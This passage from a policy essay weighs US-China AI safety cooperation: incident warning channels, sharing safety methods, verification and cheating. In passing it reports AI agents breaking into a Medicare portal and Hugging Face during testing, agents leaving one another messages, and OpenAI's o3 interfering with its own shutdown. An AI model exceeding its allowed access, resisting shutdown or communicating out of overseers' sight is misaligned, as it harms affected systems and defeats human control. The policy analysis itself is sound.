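If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, American officials would have been tempted to keep quiet, because a warning would alert Beijing to a hole in the website that American spies might want to use. But by keeping quiet, they would lose the chance to explain the accident before China found it. The two governments could reduce this temptation by agreeing that the channel's staff will pass on a warning within a fixed time, without asking the intelligence agencies for permission.

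The US-China channel would not have helped Australia anyway, because Australia isn't part of it. Neither is any other country without frontier AI of its own. A wider agreement like the 1986 one would cover them. Until there is one, Washington and Beijing could each promise to send the same warning to any country an incident affects.

### Can a state share safety methods with a rival?

A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops people from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In 1962 American officials described the idea in public, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt it. The United States would be safer if no Soviet officer could fire a weapon on his own initiative.

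Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) examines how the United States has shared nuclear safety and security technology with other states, including rivals. He argues that the complexity of the technology matters a lot. A rival can learn a simple idea from a speech or a short meeting, but sharing a complex system requires long contact between experts, because much of the necessary knowledge isn't written down. The experts also have to trust each other enough not to fear for their secrets. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian scientists built this kind of relationship and worked together for years to secure Russian weapons and materials. China did not get comparable help with weapon locks in the 1990s.

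Many lessons of the 2026 incidents are simple in Ding's sense. A developer can physically disconnect a test from the internet instead of relying on a setting, watch agents while they run, and stop a test when agents start leaving one another messages. Chinese laboratories can already learn these precautions from the reports that OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face published. Getting a model to pursue the right aims is more complex, and teaching a rival to do it might mean showing its engineers how the best American models work.

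*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, assesses whether joint safety research could advance dangerous capabilities, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give someone an opening to do harm. It concludes that verification and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it, ideally without exposing the system itself. Shared protocols include agreed procedures for handling an incident.

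By these criteria, Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing models needs some care. Tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may reveal which steps are difficult and how to get past them. Governments could instead exchange the general design of such tests and their results, and keep the questions secret. The plan concerns checks before a model's release, but models can also do harm while they are being trained and tested. OpenAI's agents broke into the Medicare portal and Hugging Face during that stage, so the two countries should also discuss how to run the tests safely.

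### Would Beijing cheat?

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), an essay from the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that China wants international rules on AI because it is behind and intends to break them. Dodge and Hochberg expect American companies to obey because US courts enforce treaties, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. They also consider real verification almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or help a criminal.

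If Trump's "joint guardrails" turned out to include limits on how powerful AI may become, the United States would need a way to check that China was keeping to them. Nobody has demonstrated a reliable one, which is a serious objection to any treaty with such limits.

The objection is much weaker against a warning channel, which doesn't limit anybody's AI. If China failed to report an accident, the United States would be no worse off than without the channel, provided it kept up its own defences and intelligence. China would also have a selfish reason to report some accidents, since the United States might mistake a runaway agent for an attack and retaliate.

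A dishonest government could still launch an attack and use the channel to report it as an accident. The receiving government should therefore check a warning against the developer's records, as it would a denial. A false alarm would also make the receiving government less likely to believe the sender's next warning.

Dodge and Hochberg cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 interfered with its own shutdown, and say the tests show the importance of controlling the spread of the most advanced AI. They propose denying China chips and other inputs and developing American AI as fast as possible. Neither measure would help Beijing learn that an agent in one of its networks had come from an American laboratory by mistake.

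### Does Washington use safety to hold China back?

Chinese officials have grounds to suspect that a proposal to slow down for safety is another way to keep China in second place. Bessent has said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead, and the latest chip restrictions came three days before the Shenzhen summit. Many of the Americans who write about careless Chinese developers also want tighter export controls.

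But an incident channel wouldn't restrict China's AI either, and in the short term it might require more from the United States. Nearly all the known break-ins by runaway agents in 2026 involved American models, so an honest American government would probably have sent most of the warnings. The Chinese government would have learned about those failures while admitting few of its own.

Washington could make its good faith easier to believe by accepting every duty it asks of China, including making its own companies report. It could also keep chips out of the safety talks, as it did in September. The underlying dispute would remain. China might still refuse to cooperate on safety to try to win concessions on chips, and the United States might threaten to withdraw from the channel whenever trade talks went badly. Both should keep the channel going because either may need it, as they would an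 arrangement for rescue at sea.

### Could the help speed up the recipient?

A government that shares a safety method with a rival might sometimes make the rival's AI more powerful as well as safer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce better ones, began partly as a safety method. It also helped turn erratic language models into products that millions of people wanted to use.

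Safety measures can also encourage people to take more risks. An army with good locks on its nuclear weapons may move them closer to the front. A developer that trusts its monitoring may run more agents or give them harder hacking exercises. The model by Stafford and colleagues would predict this for some races.

The risk is small for the measures that would have helped most in 2026. Instructions for disconnecting a test environment, reporting an incident or shutting down a data centre in an orderly way do not teach anyone to build a better model. Such measures may slow development slightly, because staff have to stop and investigate alarms.

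Sharing a safety method that also improves capability makes a rival both safer and stronger. Whether a state should share such methods depends partly on which danger it fears more. If it mainly fears domination, it should be reluctant to share them at all. If it mainly fears an accident, sharing makes more sense when the rival is already close to the frontier, because the rival then gains little capability and its failures could do the most damage. By American government estimates, China's best models were about six to eight months behind the frontier in 2026, so the case for helping China contain its models was already strong, but the case for sharing training methods was much more doubtful.
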